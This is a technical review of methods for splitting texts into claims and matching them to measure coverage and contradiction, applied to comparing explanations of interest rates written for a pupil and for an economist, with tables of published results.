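Wanner and colleagues tested how much the method matters by taking biographies of 500 people from each of 12 language models and changing only how they split the biographies into claims. FActScore is the share of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports, so ideally it would not have changed.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Faithful claims | FActScore |
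|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| "Split as much as possible" prompt | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| PredPatt (rules) | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Properties and relations prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The scores range from 24.1% to 35.3%, but PredPatt accounts for most of the spread, and the five prompts differ by only 2.3 points. Removing unfaithful claims raised PredPatt's score only to 27.6%, so those claims explain just part of the gap. The researchers suspect that many of PredPatt's claims, like "Rights are civil", are too trivial to appear in Wikipedia.

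PredPatt also changed the models' accuracy ranking. GPT-4's biographies ranked first with every prompt-based method but third with PredPatt, behind those of ChatGPT and the open model Alpaca 65B.

The shortest and longest lists both gave a score of 33.0%. A finer split can separate the true part of a half-true claim from the false part, which raises the score, but it can also turn one false claim into several, which lowers it. These effects may have cancelled out on average, but they don't have to for a single text. For GPT-4's biographies, scores ranged from 51.1% to 56.1% depending on the prompt.

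These results date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 did the splitting. Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with much stronger models on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, scores from three splitting methods correlated almost equally well with human scores (0.88 to 0.89) and differed from them by 8 or 9 percentage points on average. So the choice of method may now matter less for ranking texts by accuracy, although individual scores remain rough.

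### When splitting helps a checker and when it hurts

Splitting gives the checker simpler statements to judge, but each extra claim is another chance for error. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, measured both effects in fact-checking. Their program split a text into claims, searched for evidence on each, had a checker score each one and combined the scores into one verdict on the text. They compared the balanced accuracy of this method, which is the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, with that of checking the text unsplit.

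On single statements from Wikipedia, splitting with FActScore's prompt raised the score of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On longer answers by ChatGPT, whether splitting helped depended on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 65.3% to 67.3% with VeriScore, a prompt that extracts only verifiable claims, but fell to 57.9% with FActScore's.

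The researchers read cases in which splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one and found four kinds of error. Each would distort an audience comparison differently.

| Error | Example | Likely effect on an audience comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A text gives the reason why France cancelled visas, but the claims mention only the cancellations | Hides a difference in the reasons given |
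| Ambiguity | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", with no word on which bacterium | Makes the label unreliable |
| Over-splitting | Separate claims for trivial or repeated points | Increases the number of claims |
| Changed meaning | A text claims that two men founded the World Bank, and the splitter returns that they did not | Creates or hides a contradiction |

The World Bank example is the most worrying because the splitter seems to have corrected a falsehood in the text. A model with knowledge of monetary policy might likewise replace "almost at once" in Text A with a realistic delay, which would remove the contradiction with Text B before the claims were checked.

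The errors with FActScore's prompt were mostly over-splitting, while VeriScore's prompt more often left information out. Showing the model definitions of these errors and asking it to revise its list of claims helped considerably. With FActScore's prompt, accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. Let *A(k)* be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, with *k*ₒ for the original text and *k*_d for the simpler claims. Let *e*ᵣ be the error from searching for evidence once, and *E* the combined error from splitting and from searching many times. The change in accuracy is then

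$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

Suppose *e*ᵣ is 5% and *E* is 15%. A weak checker that scores 60% on whole texts and 75% on single claims gains about 7 points from splitting (0.75 × 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.95). A strong checker that scores 85% on whole texts and 90% on single claims loses about 4 points. The researchers did not measure *E*, so the formula explains the pattern but can't predict when splitting will improve accuracy.

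In one test, the effect of splitting on accuracy depended on the length of the text. GPT-4o was told to split texts made of one to nine statements from Bing Chat answers into a fixed number of claims. For a single statement, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For six statements, it rose from 0.68 without splitting to 0.79 with two claims, then fell back to 0.68 with nine.

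The best size of claim may also depend on the checker. Lu and colleagues built claims containing between one and 16 facts and recorded how confident several small checkers were. When given retrieved evidence, one based on Llama 3 was most confident about single facts, another about pairs and a third about groups of four. The third result means little because that checker's confidence stayed between 0.535 and 0.538 at every size. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. When the researchers trained a program to choose the size that made the checker most confident, accuracy improved clearly on one of their two datasets but hardly at all on the other.

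Comparing explanations written for different audiences avoids some of these problems. The other explanation serves as the evidence, so there are no errors from searching for it. One wrong verdict also only slightly changes the share of claims entailed, rather than reversing a verdict on the whole text.

### Which of the two texts to split

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether an LLM judge does better if it splits a text into claims before giving a verdict. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang compared four prompts, in which the judge was asked to split the candidate, split the reference, split both, or judge the candidate as a whole.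 The prompts were about equally detailed, and each verdict took a single call.

On 200 questions from a dataset called ASQA, whose reference answers cover several readings of an ambiguous question, the judges were right this often:

| What the judge did | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Judged it as a whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
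| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Splitting only the answer did worst because a list of what an answer contains cannot show what the answer leaves out. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split only the answer, but 87% when it split the reference.

The same thing would happen if a tester split only the pupil's text. Each of its claims might follow from the economist's text, and the comparison would still miss everything the pupil wasn't told. The tester needs both lists of claims, because the pupil's list reveals additions and contradictions but finding omissions requires the economist's. It seems safer to check the two lists in separate calls, since judges that split both texts at once did worse here than those that split only the reference.

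The ASQA figures make the winning method look better than it is, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping only the first half of the reference's answers, and splitting the reference exposes that kind of gap. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand, more leniently, and accepted some that were correct but incomplete. By those labels, splitting the reference came last for every judge, though only by a few answers. So the ranking depends on whether an omission counts as a fault, which is another reason to record omissions separately.

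On common misconceptions, splitting the answer was more accurate than judging it whole with Gemini Flash Lite (96.3% against 93.0%) and about equally accurate with Opus 4.6. On ASQA, splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens (words or parts of words) than judging the whole answer, and splitting both the reference and the answer used 71–74% more.

### Claims of different sizes for different audiences

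If a splitter always put the same amount of information into a claim, the two directions of a comparison would at least be on the same scale. The trouble starts when claims from one audience's text are larger than claims from the other's. Suppose the other explanation entails a share *p* of the facts in a text, and the splitter puts *m* facts into each claim. A claim is entailed only if all its facts are, so if the shared facts are spread at random,

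$$\text{coverage} = p^{\,m}$$

With *p* = 0.8, coverage is 80% for single facts, 64% for pairs and 51% for groups of three. Contradictions also become more frequent as claims combine more facts, because one conflicting fact makes the whole claim a contradiction. If 5% of facts conflict, the contradiction rate is 5% for single facts but almost 10% for pairs.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows an effect of about this size. The researchers graded the same Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies against Wikipedia by claim and by sentence, and 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. The formula gives 52% for sentences with two facts and 38% for three. The match is only rough, since errors tend to cluster and the 72% figure excludes subjective claims.

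The pupil's and the economist's texts might each share 80% of their facts with the other, while the splitter puts two facts into each of the pupil's claims and one into each of the economist's. The economist's text would then cover 64% of the pupil's claims, while the pupil's text would cover 80% of the economist's. It would look as if the model had added more material for the pupil, although the overlap in facts is the same in both directions.

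Using the same prompt for both texts does not rule this out. Based on the averages Hu and colleagues report, FActScore's prompt produced about one claim per 8.6 tokens on single Wikipedia statements and one per 6.1 tokens on long Bing Chat answers. The WiCE prompt did the opposite, producing about one claim per 10.9 tokens on the Wikipedia statements and one per 19.2 on the Bing Chat answers. These texts differ in subject and length as well as style, so the comparison can't show whether simple or technical explanations are split more coarsely, but it does show that the direction of the bias can depend on the prompt.

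The worked examples largely determine how finely a model splits, so it is sensible to include both simple and technical sentences among them, split equally finely. The tester can also report the number of claims for each audience and repeat the comparison with a coarser split to see whether the difference between audiences remains. Forcing the model to return the same number of claims for both texts is less helpful. It makes the denominators equal, but if the economist's text contains twice as many facts, each of its claims will contain twice as many on average.

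## What gets lost when a claim is taken out of its explanation?

Splitting an explanation into separate claims can lose the links between them, which are part of how it shows that one thing leads to another. "Interest rates rose" and "people bought less" can both be true even if the first did not cause the second. Splitting a biography usually does little harm, because where someone was born doesn't depend on what they did for a living.

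Small words can also change what a claim means. "If" limits it to certain conditions, "usually" allows exceptions, and "mainly" ranks one cause above the others. Splitting can also easily turn a reported opinion into a stated fact. "Critics say the policy reduces employment" is true as long as critics do say it, but a splitter that drops the first two words leaves a claim about the policy itself. When comparing texts written for partisan readers, this could make a text that reports an accusation look the same as one that makes it.

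Some splitters deliberately remove words that express uncertainty. *HEDGE* (2026) describes a memory system for debates between AI agents. Its prompt for extracting facts instructs the model to remove opinions and "uncertainty markers" and also to keep the facts faithful to the passage, but a model can't always do both.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that a split can preserve truth and still lose what a text implies. For example, "The government cut the tax, and unemployment rose" suggests that the tax cut caused the rise, but this implication is lost when the two halves are listed as separate claims.

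### A careless split of Text B

Text B tells the economist that a higher policy rate "usually lowers inflation after one to two years, mainly by reducing demand and partly by strengthening the currency". A careless split might give:

1. A higher policy rate lowers inflation.
2. Inflation falls after one to two years.
3. Demand falls.
4. The currency gets stronger.

The hedged causal statement has become four unqualified claims. The word "usually" is missing, the second claim no longer shows what the delay follows, and the last two claims are no longer connected to interest rates or inflation.

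The second claim no longer mentions a rise in rates, so a checker could reasonably read it as a forecast and label it neutral, which would hide its contradiction with Text A over timing.

A careless split can also create a contradiction. If Text A described one rate rise after which prices stopped rising almost at once, Text B would still be compatible with it because Text B says "usually". Without that word, "A higher policy rate lowers inflation after one to two years" looks like a rule with no exceptions, and Text A's case contradicts it. Dropping "partly" can cause a similar problem. "A higher policy rate lowers inflation by strengthening the currency" seems to be an alternative to Text A's explanation, in which prices stop rising because people buy less, although Text B includes both causes.

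Splitting damages only the text that is split, since the checker receives the other one whole. When Text A's claims are compared with the full Text B, Text B still links the delay to the rise in rates, so the checker can find the conflict. Contradiction is symmetric, so finding one in only one direction suggests that the splitter lost something or the checker made a mistake.

### Putting the context back

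The usual remedy is decontextualization, rewriting a claim so readers can understand it without the text it came from. The second claim above would become "Inflation falls one to two years after a rise in the policy rate."

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) lists the kinds of edit this involves. Most complete names, replace pronouns or add background, but one removes discourse markers, words such as "however" and "therefore" that connect a sentence to its neighbours. Removing them is harmless in most biographies, but in an explanation "therefore" may be the only sign of a causal link.

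Decontextualization also conflicts with atomicity, because each addition puts more information into the claim. In an example from the paper, a text calls the film-maker Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting the text without adding context gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential. Only the second is false. If a model then adds context to the claims, all three mention the 1930s and are false. If the model adds context before splitting, it can extract the same true claim, such as "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", from several sentences, and the claim is counted each time.

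Similarly, if a model added "after one to two years" to every claim from Text B, Text A would contradict all of them, although the texts disagree about only one thing.

Wanner and colleagues measured how much the choice matters, using the biographies by 12 language models from the earlier comparison of splitting methods. They tried splitting alone, splitting before adding context, adding context before splitting, and a single prompt that did both and returned each claim in a short version and a version with context. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini split the text, and a small Llama model checked the claims against Wikipedia.

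They also tried two ways of checking. The standard way gives the checker a single statement. Their own method, DnDScore, gives it a claim and its context separately and tells it to verify only the claim.

| What the checker received | Claims per biography | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Short claim, no context | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Short claim from the joint prompt | 36.0 | 35.9% |
| Claim from a sentence with added context | 45.5 | 44.6% |
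| Claim with context added after splitting | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Claim with context from the joint prompt | 36.0 | 47.7% |
| DnDScore: short claim and original sentence | 43.5 | 41.5% |
| DnDScore: short claim and its version with context | 43.5 | 46.4% |
| DnDScore: both versions from the joint prompt | 36.0 | 51.6% |
| DnDScore: claim from a sentence with added context, and that sentence | 45.5 | 61.5% |

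The scores range from 33.0% to 61.5% for the same biographies. In the earlier comparison, five splitting prompts differed by only 2.3 points on the same texts, so how context was handled mattered far more here than the size of the claims.

With the joint prompt, checking the version of each claim with context instead of the short version changed about 19% of verdicts, mostly from unsupported to supported. In almost half of the changes to supported, the rewriting had replaced a pronoun. For instance, "She has appeared in several television series" was judged unsupported, but became supported once "she" was replaced with "Susan Sarandon". Much of the gain therefore came from knowing who a claim was about. When two explanations answer the same question, the subject is usually clear and the missing context is more often a condition or a cause, so adding context could have quite a different effect.

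The paper compares the scores with each other and not with human verdicts, so a higher score is not necessarily more accurate. Repeated claims raised some of the scores. The 44.6% in the table fell to 40.9% when the researchers removed duplicates.

Still, keeping a claim separate from its context seems a good idea for explanations. In one biography, the rewriting model added a wrong name to a true claim that a Mexican wrestler had begun his career. The standard check rejected the claim with the name added, while DnDScore accepted the original claim. For Text A, a checker could receive "Prices stop rising almost at once" as the claim and "after the central bank raises interest rates" as context, and judge only the timing.

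### Leaving out what is unclear

Rewriting a sentence works only if the model can determine the sentence's meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, which extracts no claims from a sentence when its meaning is unclear. In each of Claimify's three stages, a language model receives the sentence, some of the surrounding text and the original question.

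In the selection stage, the model removes anything nobody could verify, such as an opinion or a recommendation, and drops the sentence if nothing is left. In the disambiguation stage, it looks for words that could refer to different things and for grammar that allows several readings. For example, if a sentence says John stressed how much executives helped him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", the remark about mentorship might come from either John or the writer. If readers would probably agree on one reading given the context, the model rewrites the sentence to make that reading clear. If not, it drops the whole sentence, even if parts of it are unambiguous.

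In the last stage, the model splits what remains into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show readers which words the model added. When comparing explanations for different audiences, they would also help show whether a contradiction comes from the claim itself or from the added context.

Metropolitansky and Larson used 396 Bing Chat answers to compare Claimify with VeriScore, the joint prompt from *DNDSCORE*, and SAFE, which splits answers into claims with a version of FActScore's prompt and then adds context. They ran all four methods with GPT-4o. They also used GPT-4o to judge the results, because it agreed with the researchers' labels more often than an NLI model did.

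| Method | Faithful claims | Verifiable information kept | Unverifiable information left out | No harmful loss of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| Joint prompt | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify best balances being faithful to the source, keeping verifiable information, and leaving out unverifiable material. VeriScore is just as faithful but loses almost half of the verifiable information. The joint prompt keeps the most verifiable information, but it also keeps most of the opinions and other unverifiable material.

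Even 99% faithfulness is weak evidence that a list of claims preserves the explanation it came from. If the splitter drops "usually", the claim becomes stronger than the source, and a strict judge should reject it. But the two claims left after dropping a "because" are weaker than the source and still follow from it, so a list with no causal links could be perfectly faithful.

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether missing context matters. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" sounds complete, but a fact-checker might call it false after finding that he opposes regulation of healthcare. For each claim, they had a model write a version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both the original and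 the fuller version, and compared the verdicts.

The two versions of Claimify's claims got different verdicts in 11.5% of cases when checked using Google. In another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the original claim did not support the fuller one. The other methods did only slightly worse, so about a fifth of each method's claims had lost context that mattered. Some of this may be because the two searches found different pages. An audience comparison could use the same test without any search, by checking both versions of a claim against the explanation given to the other audience and counting how often the entailment label changes.

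Dropping unclear sentences makes sense in fact-checking, where a wrong claim is worse than a missing one, but it may produce false omissions in a comparison between audiences. If the splitter drops a vague sentence from the pupil's text and keeps a precise one from the economist's, the comparison may miss some of the agreement between the two texts in one direction. Reporting how many sentences the splitter dropped for each audience would help.

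### Facts with qualifiers attached

TriQua, the method by Liu and colleagues, keeps details attached to the fact they modify instead of turning them into separate sentences. Each fact has a core of subject, relation and object, plus any number of labelled qualifiers for things like time, cause, condition or source. Text B might become:

- **Core:** a higher policy rate / usually lowers / inflation
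- **Time:** after one to two years
- **Main mechanism:** reducing demand
- **Partial mechanism:** strengthening the currency

The prompt requires words such as "can", "may" and "not" to stay inside the relation, so that they remain attached to what they modify. Reported opinions keep attributions such as "critics say", because the person or group becomes the subject and the opinion becomes the object. But the prompt excludes predictions and hypothetical scenarios, and explanations often contain both.

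The core of a fact and each of its qualifiers then count as separate units, and the checker marks which of them is wrong. Text A would contradict one of the four units, the time. If the whole fact counted as a single claim, the contradiction rate for Text B would be 100%.

Scoring the parts separately brought the results closer to human judgement. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, the scores for ChatGPT's biographies differed from human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.2 points when each fact was scored as a whole. The difference also shrank for the four other models tested.

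Liu and colleagues also tested 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business, psychology and virology, which are closer to explanations than the biographies are. Of the plain triples without qualifiers, 99.5% were faithful on the biographies but only 92.9% on these answers. TriQua reached 98.5% on the answers, and VeriScore, which writes full sentences, reached 97.0%. VeriScore's claims were more often understandable alone than TriQua's (98.0% against 95.4%). An LLM judge produced all these figures, and a second judge ranked the methods in the same order on the GPT-4 answers.

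TriQua's format cannot directly express a causal chain, such as loans costing more, which makes people buy less, which stops prices from rising. A qualifier may modify only the core, never another qualifier, so the model has to spread the chain over several facts or squeeze it into one long phrase. On a collection of short, difficult claims, TriQua scored higher overall than the other two splitting methods, but VeriScore's sentences did better on the part that required combining several facts. Checking the claims without splitting them scored best, at 86.2 against TriQua's 85.9 with the largest Qwen3.5 model and 87.6 against 83.5 with a smaller one.

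### Checking fragments again with the full claim in view

Another option is to split the claim, check the parts, and then check the whole. *The Warrant Gap* tested this in June 2026 with three small open models on four fact-checking datasets. The system sorted each claim into up to six slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. It looked for evidence on each slot and combined the results into a verdict. The model then checked the evidence against the full claim and could reverse the verdict.

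The researchers worried about what they call patchwork, where each part of a claim is supported, but by documents about different events. Explanations have a similar problem. An economist's text might mention expensive loans, weak demand and falling inflation in separate sentences without connecting them as the pupil's text does. Each of the pupil's claims would still pass the entailment check, which would not detect the missing connections.

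To test robustness, the researchers replaced the six slots with ordinary atomic claims. The table shows each version's accuracy on FEVER, a dataset of short claims about facts in Wikipedia.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, no split | 88.2% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| Six slots | 64.6% | 69.0% | 61.1% |
| Six slots, then the full claim | 84.5% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
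| Atomic claims | 87.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Atomic claims, each with the full claim in view | 88.1% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Gemma's accuracy fell by 27.6 points when short claims were split into fixed slots, the largest loss in the study. Across all model and dataset combinations where slots lowered accuracy, the second check recovered 53.2% of the loss. Splitting into atomic claims never lowered accuracy by more than 7.4 points compared with not splitting, and sometimes raised it. So most of the damage came from forcing short claims into fixed slots rather than from splitting itself.

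The second check was less useful with atomic claims. Accuracy rose in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in 11 of the 12, a smaller share of the "supported" verdicts had evidence that entailed the claim, according to an NLI model. Seeing the full claim apparently made the models more likely to accept a fragment. In an audience comparison, that could raise coverage without any increase in shared content. *The Warrant Gap* also warns that the six slots suit events better than long causal chains. Its tests used claims to be verified, not explanations.

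### Recording the links between claims

None of these methods directly checks whether two texts connect the same facts in the same way. Checking this requires a splitter that records the links between claims as well as the claims.

*LoCal* (2025) does this for fact-checking with several language-model agents. According to *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of the field, one agent splits the claim, others work on the parts, and two evaluators check the solution's logical consistency and test it with counterfactuals. *LoCal* clearly beat every method it was compared with on two datasets, but that result is for the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

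Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST Agents*, borrowed the idea. Their splitter returns a list of claims, a logical formula that combines them and a list of causal links. The system checks each claim, then works out from the formula whether the whole statement is true. It rewrites "if A, then B" as

$$\neg A \lor B$$

which means "A is false, or B is true". This is standard logic but a poor model of causation. Take A as "the central bank raised rates" and B as "prices stopped rising". The formula is true whenever both happened, even if prices stopped rising because oil got cheaper. It is also true whenever the bank did not raise rates, whatever happened to prices.

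The results were weak. On short political statements, the system answered "uncertain" about 82% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for a simpler version without the formula. Its accuracy was 49.5% when "uncertain" counted as false and 52.0% when it counted as true. The simpler version scored 48.5% and 52.0%, and an older classifier trained on the dataset scored 65.2%. Gaddam and colleagues added the formula and a panel of four differently prompted checkers at the same time, so the formula's contribution can't be determined from these figures.

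Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025), in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, compare the links between events. Their program extracts chains of events from a claim and from the evidence, matches similar events and applies rules to find inconsistencies between the chains. Lisena's summary of the work lists four kinds of link: cause, prevent, enable and intend. The researchers tested the method on two fact-checking datasets and present it as a first baseline.

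This leaves two options for causal explanations. A tester can treat each link as a separate claim, such as "Prices stop rising because people buy less", and send it to the same checker as the other claims. This is simple, but a link claim contains the events it connects, so a single difference may count more than once. Text B, the pupil's text, doesn't mention loans, so it misses two claims from the fine split of Text A: that loans cost more, and that people buy less because of it.

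The other option is to match the events first and compare the links separately. The tester could then see that two texts contain the same facts but connect them differently. However, the program has to recognise that "people buy less" and "reducing demand" are the same event, and every mistake in matching events also affects the comparison of links.

Rebboud and colleagues directly tested comparing links separately, but only between claims and evidence. The evidence for treating links as claims is less direct. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, the model names the causal, temporal and attribution links in a sentence before splitting it, then keeps them in the claims. The trained system scored 71.8 on average, against 69.8 for VeriScore, but the same prompt without training scored only 69.2. The researchers did not measure the effect of removing the step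 that names the links. None of these studies tested either option on explanations written for different audiences.

For a first comparison between audiences, treating links as claims is easier because it needs no new checker. If the splitter marks the links, the tester can also report their results separately from the other claims' results.

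## How are two lists of claims matched and turned into a score?

Two lists of claims rarely line up one to one. A single claim in the pupil's text may correspond to three in the economist's, or to none, so a program has to find what to compare each claim with before it can count anything. For two explanations, A and B, the whole procedure has five steps:

1. A splitter turns A into *m* claims and B into *n* claims.
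2. For each claim from A, an embedding model finds the most similar sentences or claims in B.
3. A checker reads the claim together with these candidates, or with the whole of B, and returns entailment, contradiction or neutral.
4. Steps 2 and 3 run again for each claim from B, with A as the text to check against.
5. A program counts the labels in each direction and divides by *m* or *n*.

Step 2 only saves work. If the checker can read a whole explanation at once, the tester can leave this step out.

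### Finding candidate matches

*Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure like this to find facts that English Wikipedia lacks. It compares 300 English biographies of women with the French, Chinese or Azerbaijani article on the same person. On average, the English article has 31 claims and the other article has 89, which makes about 2,760 possible pairs. For each claim from the other article, the program keeps at most five English claims, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so a language model judges at most about 450 pairs.

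The threshold removes unrelated claims but can't separate matching claims from contradictory ones. In 600 test pairs, the average similarity was 0.359 for unrelated claims and between 0.843 and 0.960 for matching ones, depending on how closely they matched. Contradictory claims averaged 0.885, within the range for matches, so the language model still has to decide whether two similar claims agree. A claim with no candidates counts as unmatched without further checks, so too high a threshold would create false omissions. At a threshold of 0.7, 96% of claims kept at least one candidate.

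Song and colleagues use finer labels than the usual three. Their labels distinguish claims that match exactly, pairs where only one claim adds detail, pairs where both do, claims that contradict each other, and claims about different facts. The model they chose, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 93.2% accuracy across the labels. That figure probably overstates its accuracy on real articles, because GPT-5.1 made most of the test pairs by editing exact matches, and claims from real articles overlap in messier ways.

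The English articles fully covered 13.9% of the claims from the other articles and partly matched another 26.2%, missing some of the detail. They conflicted with 11.4% and contained nothing relevant to the rest. Coverage is therefore 14% without the partial matches and 40% with them. Partial matches don't count under strict entailment, since "she studied in Paris" does not entail "she studied law in Paris".

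*X-PARADE* (2024) offers another way to treat such cases. In that study, people compared Wikipedia paragraphs across languages and marked each piece of information as the same, new, or new but possible to infer. The automatic methods tested on this task varied in how well they handled the last category, and all performed worse than people.

### InfoGap and WikiGap

InfoGap (Samir and colleagues, 2024) is one of the working systems closest to an audience comparison. It finds facts that one language edition of Wikipedia contains and another lacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension on it and describe the steps in *WikiGap*. GPT-4o splits each paragraph into facts. A multilingual embedding model then finds the three most similar facts in the other edition, and GPT-4o decides whether a reader could infer the original fact from any of them. The fact counts as shared if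 a reader could, and otherwise as a gap.

The extension shows readers of an English article up to ten facts from each of the French, Russian and Chinese editions. For Peking duck, it found 23 French, 13 Russian and 69 Chinese facts that the English article lacked. One of the French claims was that the dish became a favourite of Empress Cixi in the 18th century. Cixi was born in 1835, so the error came from either the article or the program. A claim missing from one edition therefore should not necessarily be added to it.

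Wang and colleagues chose French and Russian because the original study had validated InfoGap for those languages. For Chinese, they ran their own human evaluation and reported comparable performance without giving figures. They also gave 21 people a quiz about food. Participants got 91% right in about 12 minutes with the extension, compared with 73% in 21 minutes using Wikipedia's ordinary language links. But the questions came from facts that the extension displayed, so the result is better evidence that the extension is convenient than that its matching is accurate.

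InfoGap has no label for contradiction. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which also compares Wikipedia editions, describes InfoGap as measuring which facts an edition includes. If the French and English articles gave different dates for the same event, neither claim would follow from the other, and InfoGap would report two gaps. In an audience test, the same rule would count the disagreement over timing between the pupil's and the economist's texts as two omissions.

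### Checking against single claims or the whole text

Support for a claim may be spread over several sentences. Suppose an explanation for homeowners contains these two:

> "A higher policy rate makes mortgages more expensive. When mortgages get more expensive, families spend less in shops."

An explanation for shopkeepers claims that a higher policy rate makes families spend less in shops. Two sentences in the other explanation entail this together, but neither does alone. A checker that compares the claim with one sentence at a time returns neutral twice and reports an omission, while one that compares the claim with the whole text can find the entailment.

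Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limit in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*. They compared claims with single sentences partly because their NLI model became less accurate on texts longer than about 400 tokens. The limit mattered little for them because most sentences in their documents made sense alone. Checking claims against the whole text suits explanations better, because explanations depend more on reasoning across sentences and current language models can read far longer texts. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) states that one claim may need several premises, and instructs the model to cite at least two passages when they settle the claim only together.

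A compromise is to check each claim against the other explanation's complete list of claims. This lets the checker combine claims, but only if the splitter has kept the links between them. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) use this method in *Beyond Questions*, a test of what models know, to see how many reference facts follow from everything a model has listed.

The choice can change the results completely. In December 2025, Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six programs that explain why a shopper might like a product. They extracted claims from customers' real reviews to build reference explanations, then measured how well these supported the claims in the generated ones. One score came from checking each claim against the whole reference explanation. The other came from comparing it with every reference claim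 separately and keeping the highest entailment probability. For mobile phones and accessories, the two scores almost reversed the ranking:

| Program | Against the whole reference | Against single reference claims |
|---|---|---|
| XRec | 32.3% (1st) | 10.4% (6th) |
| Att2Seq | 28.2% (2nd) | 11.0% (5th) |
| CER | 26.0% (3rd) | 18.8% (3rd) |
| PETER | 22.4% (4th) | 16.2% (4th) |
| PEPLER | 21.5% (5th) | 22.4% (2nd) |
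| NRT | 11.1% (6th) | 24.8% (1st) |

XRec came first by one score and last by the other in four of the five product categories. Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to the difference between whole texts and single claims. That is plausible, but they also changed the checker, using a small Llama model for whole texts and a DeBERTa NLI model for pairs of claims. They would have needed to use the same checker for both to isolate the effect.

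NRT's first place is also misleading. The researchers say a program can inflate this score by making few claims and sticking to ones common in reviews. NRT scored only 3.7% in the other direction, which measures how much of the reference explanation the program's claims support.

Keeping the highest score also favours longer texts, because each extra comparison is another chance of a false match. If a checker wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated pairs, and its mistakes are independent, a claim with no real match has a 15% chance of being falsely matched when compared with eight claims and a 22% chance with twelve. An economist's long text could therefore seem to cover more of a pupil's text than it does. Checking each claim against the whole text at once takes only one decision per claim, so errors don't build up this way.

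### Coverage, contradiction and the neutral remainder

Once every claim has a label, the arithmetic is simple. Let *a*₁ to *a*ₘ be the claims from explanation A. Then

$$\text{coverage}_A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\,B \text{ entails } a_i\,]$$

$$\text{contradiction rate}_A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\,B \text{ contradicts } a_i\,]$$

$$\text{neutral remainder}_A = 1-\text{coverage}_A-\text{contradiction rate}_A$$

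where each term in the sums is again 1 or 0. The formulas for B have the same form, with its *n* claims checked against A.

Suppose a longer explanation of interest rates for a pupil (A) contains 8 claims and one for an economist (B) contains 12. The checker returns these labels:

| Claims from | Number | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, checked against B | 8 | 5 (0.625) | 1 (0.125) | 2 (0.250) |
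| B, checked against A | 12 | 6 (0.500) | 1 (0.083) | 5 (0.417) |

With the economist's text as the reference, the pupil's text adds two claims and omits five. The texts contradict each other on one point, which appears once in each row. The contradiction rate is lower for B only because B has more claims.

The numbers of entailed claims, five and six, can differ. For example, the single claim "Higher rates reduce spending by families and firms" in A might entail two claims in B, one about families and one about firms. Such cases are harmless unless the splitter has listed the same fact several times. When Song and colleagues scored splitters against human lists, they gave a claim less credit if it matched several claims on the other list.

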